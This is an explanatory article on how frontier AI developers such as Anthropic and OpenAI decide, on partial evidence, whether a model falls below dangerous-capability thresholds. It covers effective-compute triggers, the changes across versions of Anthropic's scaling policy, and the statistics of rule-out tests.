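# Deciding that an AI model is below a risk threshold without full capability testing

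## Capability thresholds and the two meanings of a precautionary decision

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Several of these companies have published policies that tie the test results to safety measures. Under these policies, a model gets a standard set of protections unless it reaches a level of ability set in advance, in which case it gets stricter ones, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish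 such frameworks.

A full assessment of whether a model crosses a capability threshold takes specialists, weeks of testing and sometimes laboratory trials, and stronger models may be available before a trial ends. Developers therefore make many of these decisions on partial evidence. Whether such a decision is sound depends on what that evidence can establish and which mistake the developer most wants to avoid.

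### What a threshold is

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, set in advance, at which existing safeguards would leave a meaningfully higher risk and the company must adopt stronger ones. The threshold concerns what people could do in the world with the model, and test scores are evidence of that. Most of the difficulties in this field come from the gap between that evidence and the real-world ability it is meant to measure.

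The biological example is the CBRN-3 threshold. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic judged this help by how much more an attacker with money, up to a year of time and no specialist training could achieve with full access to the model than with the online resources available in 2023. The company acknowledged in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It was also unsure exactly where to set the threshold, and kept an unpublished list of weapons-related abilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections.

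Each threshold comes with a set of safeguards. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each had a deployment part, to guard against misuse by the model's users, and a security part, to guard against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). ASL-2 was the baseline. A model at CBRN-3 needed both parts of ASL-3: protections that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that holds against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The security did not have to hold against a state programme that singles out the company. Anthropic required these stronger safeguards because such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

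AI research needs a different sort of threshold from weapons because the concern is that models could speed up AI progress until developers can no longer evaluate new risks in time. Anthropic set the AI R&D-4 threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. For models that reached it, the policy called for the ASL-3 security safeguards but not the ASL-3 deployment safeguards. It also called for a written argument that the company had identified and reduced the risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

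OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds in the same two areas. A model reaches High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches High in AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The two companies' biological thresholds look similar, but their baselines are two years apart and each company judges its own models, so a finding that a model is below one company's threshold does not establish that it is below the other's.

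The ASL scheme governed Anthropic's decisions in 2025, including the release of Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, but the company completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July of that year, keeps capability thresholds but separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It bases those recommendations on arguments for a model's safety instead of ASLs. The biological threshold has nearly the same wording as before but is now limited to chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The policy still uses the term "ASL-3 protections" for the measures that Anthropic promises to maintain or improve at that threshold.

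The threshold for AI research changed much more. A model now meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress twice as fast as it would be without AI's contribution, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Readers therefore have to judge a 2025 decision by the 2025 definitions.

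### What a comprehensive assessment contains

A comprehensive assessment is the full process for judging a model against a threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the assessment to determine whether the model was unlikely to reach any relevant threshold, barring surprising advances in techniques that outsiders could apply to it after training. Anthropic had to meet four criteria to conclude that it was.

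Threat model mapping comes before any testing. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what route the attack takes, which missing skill currently holds the attacker back, and what harm would follow. The assessors had to make a compelling case that they had found the most likely and most serious threat models, and that none they had left out carried substantial risk. The second claim is harder to support because no experiment can establish that a list is complete.

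The next step was the evaluations, which were meant to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Besides a low score, the assessors needed an explanation of why the model scored as it did. They also had to check at the time of testing that the score reflected the model's abilities and not a fault in the test.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, or further training. Anthropic required a demonstration that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. Because attackers may get around a model's refusals or steal the model, the testers had to use versions without the safety training that makes it decline harmful requests. These versions were also needed because the threshold concerns what the model is able to do, which a refusal does not show.

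The last criterion is forecasting. A model stays in use for months after its assessment, while methods for eliciting its capabilities improve. The assessors therefore had to estimate informally how much further training and better elicitation would raise the test results before the next comprehensive assessment. Anthropic acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate given the state of research.

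Only one of the four criteria is mainly about running tests. The other three exist because a low score can result from a weak model, a badly built test, a refusal, or a clumsy prompt, and because an ability that is absent during testing may appear a few months later.

This also makes the process slow. Anthropic hoped to finish the testing and the decision within about a month. The findings went into a Capability Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of applying the policy) had to judge. Before deploying the model, they had to share the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. The first version of the policy had called for testing every three months, and the company found that this led its teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. According to Anthropic's online log of changes to the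 policy (Anthropic, 2026), one round of evaluations in the first year finished three days late because the teams wanted to improve their elicitation. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought these omissions were unlikely to have caused a substantial underestimate, but a developer with a deadline can easily make them.

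Laboratory work requires more resources than automated testing. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers, and reserves what it calls deep dives for cases that need more evidence. These may include biological laboratory studies and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to extract dangerous help from the model. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post by Anthropic, describes an extensive laboratory trial that the company supported. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic noted that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

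### Below, above, or not ruled out

An assessment can show that a model is above a threshold, show that it is below, or fail to show either. At OpenAI, the internal committee that reviews test results can conclude that a model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for a deep dive because it cannot yet tell.

"Not ruled out" means that the evidence does not show a model to be safely below a threshold. It does not mean that the model is probably above the threshold or close to it. Anthropic anticipated in a footnote to version 2.2 that, for a substantial period, models might not be demonstrably close to a threshold even though the company could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. In that situation, the company would act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless assessors could show that it was sufficiently far below.

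The footnote turned out to be a good forecast. By February 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic wrote this while explaining why it was restructuring its commitments, so it had some reason to emphasize the ambiguity. But the same problem had already appeared in AI research. That month Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, and added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and rested on judgements "more subjective than we would like".

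Outside reviewers have since run into the same difficulty. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report and other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold for AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the dispute, METR calculated from the private report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed".

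Days later Anthropic took a firmer view. In a securities filing of 10 November, quoted by Zinner, it declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The system card (the technical document published alongside a model) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated the day before. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns a trend and the system card a single model, but they show why it matters exactly what a developer claims to have ruled out.

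### Two decisions that share a name

Faced with uncertainty, a developer can do two quite different things and describe both as precautionary.

A developer can place a model below a threshold on light evidence and allow for error by keeping a safety margin between the measured result and the threshold. For example, under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could rule out both of its thresholds for AI research by showing that a model had not reached an easier checkpoint, which was to carry out, unaided, a wide range of software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours. A model that cannot do these tasks is very unlikely to be able to replace a researcher, so the gap in difficulty between the checkpoint and the thresholds provides the margin. A model that passes the checkpoint may still be far below the real threshold, but the developer then has to test for the threshold itself.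 Other light evidence can show that a model doesn't need a comprehensive assessment at all. Under the same policy, a new model needed one only if it had made a fourfold gain on a measure of performance since the last fully assessed model, if six months of improvements in elicitation had built up, or if the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for one.

The developer can instead apply the higher safeguards without proof that the model needs them. In this approach, called precautionary classification, the developer treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold because the developer cannot show that the model has not.

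In the first case, the developer judges that the model is safe enough for the existing safeguards, and the precaution is a margin around that judgement. In the second, the developer makes no such judgement and applies stronger safeguards instead. Readers cannot tell from the word "precautionary" in an announcement which of these has happened, even though the model ends up under weaker safeguards in the first case than in the second.

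A developer that places a model below the threshold on light evidence risks a false negative, in which the model is actually above the threshold and people can misuse or steal it while it has only the weaker protections. That error may stay hidden until someone exploits it, and nobody can recall stolen weights. A developer that applies the stricter safeguards as a precaution risks a false positive, in which the model did not need them. In its policy, Anthropic expected the security half of ASL-3 alone to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks, and it argued that safeguards should be proportionate to risk so that they do not hinder progress unnecessarily. Filters aimed at weapons questions can also obstruct legitimate biologists, and Anthropic has a process for exempting trusted users.

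Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, *L* the expected loss from leaving such a model under weak safeguards, and *C* the cost of applying strict safeguards to a model that did not need them. If strict safeguards would prevent the loss, applying them is the better choice whenever *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently whenever *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). For illustration, if *L* were 99 times *C*, strict safeguards would be the better choice whenever *p* exceeded 1%. A developer could then justify them without thinking the model is probably dangerous, but would need to be at least 99% confident that the model is below the threshold to justify weaker ones. The evidence available without full testing, together with any safety margin, would have to be strong enough to support that confidence.

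Nobody can estimate these quantities very precisely. The first version of Anthropic's policy specified a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the threshold. Anthropic later dropped the figure, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict what buffer it should require. It replaced the figure with judgement, in the form of informal forecasts and an argument that the threshold is "sufficiently far away".

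A developer that classifies a model as a precaution still has to rule out higher thresholds. Under version 2.2, a company that could not show that a model was below CBRN-3 had to apply ASL-3 and then confirm in a follow-up assessment that the model did not need ASL-4. CBRN-4, the next biological threshold, concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A company could therefore apply ASL-3 because nobody had shown that a model was below CBRN-3, and decide against ASL-4 because it was satisfied that the model was below CBRN-4.

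## The rules that decide whether a full assessment is needed

Anthropic's policy called for a simpler preliminary assessment before the four-part one, to check whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last model the company had assessed in full. If it was not, Anthropic could release it without testing it against the capability thresholds. The decision therefore depended heavily on what "notably more capable" meant and which earlier model the company used for the comparison.

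### The procedure in version 2.2

Section 3.1 of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out the procedure for deciding whether a model needed a comprehensive assessment. It applied to existing models as well as new ones, because elicitation keeps improving after a release. The procedure compared each model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment, which was not necessarily the last one released.

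A model counted as notably more capable if it met either of two conditions. The first was an improvement on automated tests in risk-relevant domains equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure explained below. The second was that six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate their effect.

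The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment of a model that met neither condition, but nothing in section 3.1 allowed the officer to waive a required one. If neither condition applied and the officer did not order an assessment, the rule was that "no further testing is necessary".

That sentence applied only to the capability thresholds, and Anthropic had other reasons to test. Its baseline safeguards included publishing a model card, with evaluations, for every significant new model. It had also committed to testing for dangerous cyber abilities, before or after release, although it had not yet set a threshold for them.

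The reasoning behind the exemption is that if assessors found the earlier model far enough below a threshold, and the new model is not much stronger, then the new model is far enough below it too. The European Union's Code of Practice allows lighter evaluations on a similar basis. This reasoning holds only if the assessors of the earlier model left room for everything that might change before the next full assessment, which the forecasting criterion was meant to ensure.

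The performance condition has a weakness because it measures how much a new model has improved on the old one but not how close the old one was to the threshold. If a threefold gain would take a model across a threshold, a successor with a 3.5-fold gain would be over it, but the rule would not require a full assessment. Anthropic addressed this problem in a footnote. If an assessment showed that a model was "just barely below" a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could, but did not have to, limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures were in place.

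### What effective compute measures

Developers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single arithmetic steps. The number of operations is a poor guide to ability because newer training methods can produce a better model from the same number. Effective compute accounts for both the number of operations and improvements in training methods. Anthropic defines a *K*-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in performance equal to that from training the baseline model with *K* times as much computation.

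For example, suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, and the model scores 60% on a set of science and programming tests. The company estimates from smaller runs with the same method that it would need 4 × 10²⁵ operations to reach 70%. Any later model that scores 70% then has four times the effective compute of the first, whether the company used four times the computation, a method four times as efficient, or twice the computation with a method twice as efficient.

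Measuring effective compute reliably requires an accurate estimate of how scores change with computation. Anthropic called this measurement an open research question and said that it might replace effective compute with a similar metric. It planned to track effective compute on a weighted combination of datasets related to its thresholds, such as coding and science, but a large gain in one area can be missed in a combined figure. If the company gave two areas equal weight and averaged the gains on a logarithmic scale, a model with a fifteenfold gain in science and none in coding would show a combined gain of about 3.9 times. That would be too small to trigger the rule, even though the biological threshold depends far more on science than on coding.

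Effective compute also leaves out much of what happens after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model, before the further training that makes it a useful assistant. The company relied on the calendar condition to account for later fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. That condition is a crude substitute because six months count the same however much developers' techniques improve in that time.

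### Why the baseline must not move

Suppose Anthropic fully assesses model A, then releases model B with twice the effective compute of A, and later model C with twice that of B. B is below the fourfold trigger, so it gets only a preliminary assessment. C must have a full assessment because it has four times the effective compute of A, which is still the last fully assessed model.

If the company compared each model with the one released just before it, C would show only a twofold gain and would not need a full assessment. Neither would any later model that improved at the same rate. After five such doublings, the newest model would have 32 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model.

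The wording of version 2.2 prevents this as long as the company is strict about what counts as a comprehensive assessment. Running some automated tests on B does not make B the new baseline. The protection would fail if the company tested B only lightly, called that a comprehensive assessment, and then measured C against B. Someone checking a decision to skip the full assessment therefore needs to know which model the company used as its baseline and how it tested that model.

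### How soon a fourfold gain arrives

How often the trigger requires a full assessment depends on how fast models improve. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fourfold gain takes log 4 / log *g* years. With training compute growing fivefold and algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, *g* is 15 and a fourfold gain takes 0.51 years, or just over six months.

Anthropic published its own growth rates in a footnote on AI R&D-5, a threshold above AI R&D-4 for models that dramatically speed up AI progress. It estimated that the compute used to train leading models had grown 4.2 times a year since about 2018, and that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 a year. At these rates, a developer that keeps up with the leading models would reach a fourfold gain in nearly seven months, close to the six-month limit.

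More recent evidence suggests faster progress. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

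Converting this into effective compute requires a convention. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years did before. Growth of 15 times a year then becomes 225 times a year (15 × 15), and a fourfold gain takes half as long.

| Assumed growth per year | Combined growth per year | Time to a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
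| Compute 4.2×, algorithms 2.8× (Anthropic's estimate) | 11.8× | 6.7 months |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 3× | 15× | 6.1 months |
| The 15× rate, with progress 1.3 times as fast | 34× | 4.7 months |
| The 15× rate, with progress twice as fast | 225× | 3.1 months |
| The 15× rate, with progress three times as fast | 3,375× | 2.0 months |

The faster rows are rough, since METR's figure describes overall capability at one company and the 15× rate is an assumption about the field. If Anthropic had kept the rule, the performance condition would have required a full assessment about every three months at twice the earlier pace, a schedule Anthropic had already tried and given up. The testing and decision were supposed to take about a month, so assessments would have taken up about a third of assessors' time.

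### From three months to six

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after the round that finished three days late. The old policy had also defined the interval ambiguously. A company probably learns more from a careful evaluation that finishes late than from a punctual one that misses what the model can do. But with a longer interval, models can change more before anyone examines them closely again.

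Anthropic's own figures give a rough idea of how much more a model could improve before a full assessment under the longer interval. The company informally estimated that improvements after pretraining were worth a factor of three a year, or about 1.7 over six months and 1.3 over three. A model just short of both conditions in version 2.2 could have nearly four times the baseline model's effective compute and nearly six months of these other improvements, which multiply to a gain of about 6.9 times. With a three-month limit, the combined gain would be about 5.3 times. The first version of the policy required a sixfold buffer, which would cover a gain of 5.3 times but not 6.9. Anthropic dropped that requirement when it lengthened the interval.

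Anthropic admitted at the time that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. The exemption for small gains also depends on smooth improvement, which would make a model that is slightly better than its predecessor on general tests only slightly better at dangerous tasks. If an important ability appears suddenly instead, a twofold gain in effective compute could be enough to produce it.

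Another objection is that the preliminary assessment has no fixed deadline. Anthropic promised to test models "routinely", and outsiders could not have used that word to show that the company was late. The calendar condition partly makes up for this, since nobody needs to run a test to know that six months have passed. It does not help when a model makes a fourfold gain in two months and nobody measures it. Tracking effective compute during pretraining would catch such a gain early, but Anthropic described this only as a plan.

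Anthropic defended the looser schedule by saying that the fixed one had rushed its teams. That is a good reason to allow more time for a comprehensive assessment, but a less convincing one for leaving the preliminary assessment without a date, because automated tests are quick to run and are meant to show when the comprehensive assessment is due.

### Claude Opus 4.1

Claude Opus 4.1 is a straightforward case of a model below the trigger. Anthropic released it on 5 August 2025, 75 days after Claude Opus 4, which had undergone a comprehensive assessment. In the system card addendum, Anthropic concluded that the new model met neither condition relative to Opus 4 and that the policy required no further testing. The company voluntarily ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities and released the model under ASL-3.

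The calendar condition was not met because less than half of the six months had passed. The performance result was also unsurprising, since a growth rate of 15 times a year would bring a gain of about 1.7 times in 75 days, well short of four.

This was also one of the easier cases in which to skip a full assessment, because Opus 4 was already under ASL-3 and Opus 4.1 kept the same protections. If Anthropic had underestimated Opus 4.1's capabilities, the model would still have had the safeguards for CBRN-3, so the mistake would have mattered only if the model had come close to a threshold that called for ASL-4. When the earlier model has only baseline safeguards, an error of the same size can leave a model above CBRN-3 with no special protection against misuse.

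The voluntary tests gave Anthropic a check on its own conclusion, but they did not count as a full assessment of Opus 4.1. Under version 2.2, the company therefore still had to compare the next model with Opus 4.

### The trigger since February 2026

Anthropic had begun to move away from numerical triggers before it rewrote its policy. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it was finding AI R&D-4 hard to rule out with confidence, so it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. It did not define "clearly exceeding" as a multiple of effective compute. It published the first report under that promise, for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

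Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a rewrite published two weeks later, took the same approach. It has no fourfold trigger, no six-month condition, and no separate preliminary and comprehensive assessments. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each release. Each report covers all of the company's public models and some of those it uses only internally, and sets out the evidence on their capabilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk.

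Whether Anthropic must publish anything between Risk Reports now depends on how a new model compares with earlier ones. Under version 3.0, if the company publicly deployed a model that it judged "significantly more capable" than any model in the latest Risk Report, it had to explain, in a system card or elsewhere, how the new model changed the report's analysis. Anthropic did not define "significantly more capable" in version 3.0 and still has not done so in version 3.4.

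This trigger has different consequences from the old one. Under version 2.2, a notably more capable model had to go through a process with four criteria, and Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards if the result was inconclusive. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish an analysis of the risks of a significantly more capable model. It has promised to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, including through capability evaluations, but the policy does not prescribe the tests or how strong the evidence must be. Earlier versions went further. The first committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under such a rule, missing a trigger could mean missing a duty to stop. Missing one now would probably mean that the public learns about a model's risks later than it should.

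Version 3.3, in May 2026, "refines our approach to off-cycle updates", according to the changelog. The changelog lists no other revision of this rule between versions 3.0 and 3.4, so the differences between those two texts most likely date from version 3.3. The main difference is the baseline against which Anthropic compares a new public model. In version 3.4, the baseline is every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, in a Risk Report, system card or other document. The relevant risks are those from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings and automated research.

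The change saves Anthropic from repeating an analysis. Suppose a Risk Report covers model A, and Anthropic then releases a much stronger model B with a full analysis in its system card. If model C is only slightly better than B, version 3.0 would still require a discussion of C, because C is much stronger than A. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic compare C with B and conclude that there is nothing new to analyse.

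But the baseline can now move with each system card, which brings back the problem of successive small steps. Even if B's system card contained only a brief analysis based on automated tests, B could still serve as the baseline for C, and C for the next model. How much this matters depends on how thorough an analysis Anthropic expects for a baseline model, and the policy sets no minimum.

The next Risk Report limits this drift because it must include every public model, however small the improvement. But under version 3.4, a report describes the situation as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after one coverage date could therefore be in public use for about seven months before a Risk Report had to include it, if Anthropic did not consider it significantly more capable. Reports also do not have to discuss each model separately. In Anthropic's *Risk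 Report* (2026), published in August, the misalignment chapter covers models other than Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" in about a page.

Anthropic must publish an analysis of a model it uses only internally within 30 days of determining that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models it has analysed publicly. Version 3.0 had also counted risks from chemical and biological weapons. Leaving them out makes some sense because outsiders cannot ask an internal model for help with a weapon unless they steal it.

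Anthropic makes this determination itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the new policy is built on flexibility, that the company can change it at any time, and that readers should treat it as a plan of action, not a set of commitments. The old rule also left room for judgement, since the company chose the tests and the weights behind its effective compute figure, but its numerical threshold gave critics something to check. If the company had reported a fivefold gain and skipped the full assessment, it would have visibly broken the rule. Under the new policy, critics cannot show that the company broke a rule by deciding that a model is not "significantly" more capable.

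In each Risk Report, Anthropic must review the decisions to deploy certain models internally that it has made since the previous report, and discuss whether they still look reasonable. About once a year, it must also commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. Both checks come after the decision, and the outside review does not cover whether the company judged a model's capabilities correctly.

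### What OpenAI's framework covers

OpenAI's rule depends mainly on the kind of release. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally, so a major new model is covered even if it is only slightly more capable than the previous one. The framework also covers agentic systems (models that carry out tasks with some independence) if they substantially advance the frontier of capability, including important ones that OpenAI uses only internally. Incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) are covered only if they show an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

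OpenAI's framework guarantees only automated tests for the models it covers, and OpenAI decides separately whether to do a deep dive. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also used automated tests to decide whether more work was needed, but it compared the results with those of an earlier model and set a fourfold trigger in advance. OpenAI did not set a general multiple like this, which leaves more to the judgement of its reviewers.

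The exemption for incremental updates is circular. OpenAI can know that an update has brought an unexpectedly large gain only if somebody has measured it, but staff have the least reason to measure updates that look minor in advance. Anthropic's preliminary assessment was meant to solve this by making a quick measurement part of the routine.

OpenAI's framework covers a situation that Anthropic's old trigger did not directly address. A significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, can bring the model back under the framework if the earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Even if the model is unchanged, with no gain in effective compute, outsiders who can retrain it may be able to remove its refusals and elicit abilities that users could not access in the original release.

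## What automated tests can and cannot rule out

Before releasing a model covered by its framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on it, and low scores can end the assessment. Anthropic also relied on automated tests when it released Claude Haiku 4.5 under its lower set of safeguards in 2025. Tests used for this purpose are called rule-out tests. They must be tests that any model above the threshold would pass, so that a model that fails is known to be below it, but they don't have to measure how dangerous the model is.

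### From a threat to a cut-off

The developer starts with a threat and works out which abilities a model would need to carry it out. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended systems. Nobody can stage enough realistic attacks to test that directly on every new model, but most such attacks require simpler abilities, such as getting from one computer on a network to another. Suppose a developer tests for that ability with 65 practice networks, each with a secret code on a computer that the model cannot reach at first. A program can then grade each attempt by checking whether the model found the code.

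The developer fixes a cut-off, say 50%, before anyone sees a score, because someone who already knows that the model scored 55% can usually find an argument for a cut-off of 60%. The cut-off should also be lower than the score that a model at the threshold would get. Anthropic's staff have often called this cut-off a "yellow line" and the threshold a "red line". Once a model scores above the yellow line, the developer can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, although the model may not have it.

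The developer tests at least two versions of the model. The helpful-only version shows what the model can do when it does not refuse. The final version may refuse some tasks, but later training may have made it better at others. The developer uses the highest score, because an attacker could benefit from any version's abilities. If that score is far enough below 50%, the developer concludes that the model lacks an ability that the attack requires and so cannot reach the threshold by that route.

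A model may have more than one route to a risk threshold, so the developer needs a rule-out test for each. A model that is poor at moving through networks could still reach OpenAI's High threshold by automating the discovery and exploitation of important software flaws. A poor test result also can't rule out the risk if attackers can manage without the ability being tested, for instance because a person can easily do that step.

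A high score is not enough to conclude that a model is above the threshold, because an attack requires other abilities that the test leaves out. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are above the threshold, and that 90 of those 100 score above the test's cut-off, as do 180 of the 900 models below the threshold. Then only a third of the 270 high-scoring models are above the threshold, compared with 10 of the 730 low-scoring models, or about 1.4%.

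In this example, a model with a high score is still probably below the threshold. A low score is strong evidence that a model is below it, but may not be enough. In the earlier illustration, where missing a danger was 99 times as bad as applying needless safeguards, the developer had to be 99% confident that the model was below the threshold. For a low score to justify that confidence, the test would have to catch at least 93 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 90. OpenAI looks for tests with both high recall (the share of dangerous models that the test catches) and high precision (the share of models it flags that are dangerous), but recall matters more for ruling out a threshold.

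### How many tasks a low score needs

A model that passes 40% of the tasks in a test might pass 50% of all the tasks that the developer could have written. To allow for this, the developer compares the cut-off with an upper confidence bound on the score instead of the score itself. The condition is

p + z·√(p(1 − p)/n) < c

where *p* is the share of tasks that the model passed, *n* is the number of tasks and *c* is the cut-off. The value of *z* depends on how much confidence the developer wants, and for a one-sided 95% bound it is 1.645. The bound is one-sided because only one error is dangerous here, which is that the model's true pass rate is higher than the test suggests.

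With an observed score of 40% and a cut-off of 50%, the second term has to be smaller than 10 percentage points. Solving for *n* gives 1.645² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1², or about 65 tasks. The required number of tasks rises steeply as the score approaches the cut-off. A score of 45% would require 268 tasks, and a score of 48% would require nearly 1,700. A developer with a small test can therefore rule out a threshold only for models that score well below the cut-off.

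The formula uses an approximation that slightly understates the number of tasks needed with samples of this size. An exact calculation raises the requirement in the example from 65 tasks to about 80. The approximation fails when a model passes no tasks, because the second term becomes zero and the formula implies that the true pass rate is certainly zero.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports tests of two reasoning models by Pattern Labs, a security firm. The larger model, o3, solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The exact 95% upper bound on its success rate at hard challenges is 53%, so these results alone don't rule out that o3 could solve half of them. Pattern Labs also examined how o3 worked and saw it mistake small setbacks for serious failures and abandon its strategy, which helped explain the low score. The firm concluded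 that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

Repeating a task does not increase *n*. An early Anthropic test of autonomy had five tasks and a cut-off of 50%, and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. This scoring is strict, but fifty attempts at five tasks still sample only five tasks. A model that passed one of them would have an upper bound of about 66%, well over the cut-off. The same problem is less obvious when a test has many questions about a few topics.

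Even with enough tasks, the confidence bound accounts only for chance in which tasks the developer included. If the model did not show its full ability, a larger test will give a more precise estimate of that ability that is still too low.

### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI calls its automated tests scalable evaluations. For each one, it sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that it treats as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it relies on such tests because it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and the testing has to keep up.

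For the biological tests, for example, experts wrote questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, including how to solve problems in the laboratory. OpenAI also checks whether the model can directly use relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials.

OpenAI's testers have to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. They use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and the best available software for letting the model plan and use tools. If OpenAI intends to release the weights, they should also consider training the model further, since outsiders could do the same. The company still treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in the world. The upper bound in the formula therefore applies only to the capability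 that testers elicited, and the safety margin has to cover any further capability the model may show in the world.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal review committee. If no score crosses its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. It can also order a deep dive to check the automated results with slower methods.

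If the committee orders a deep dive only after a high score, the experts can discover that an alarm was false, but they will never examine a dangerous model that scored low because of a weak prompt or a badly chosen task. OpenAI's framework also describes periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, which could reveal missed dangers if the experts also look at models with low scores.

o3 and o4-mini were the first models that OpenAI released under this version of its framework, and the committee found that neither reached High in any area. OpenAI had nonetheless given early access to outside evaluators, including METR and government institutes in the United States and Britain, so the decision did not rest on its own automated tests alone.

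A later OpenAI model, Astra, got high scores. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that, after a few days of internal tests, together with expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had not yet found that the model was above the threshold. It described the assessment as preliminary and had not classified Astra as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

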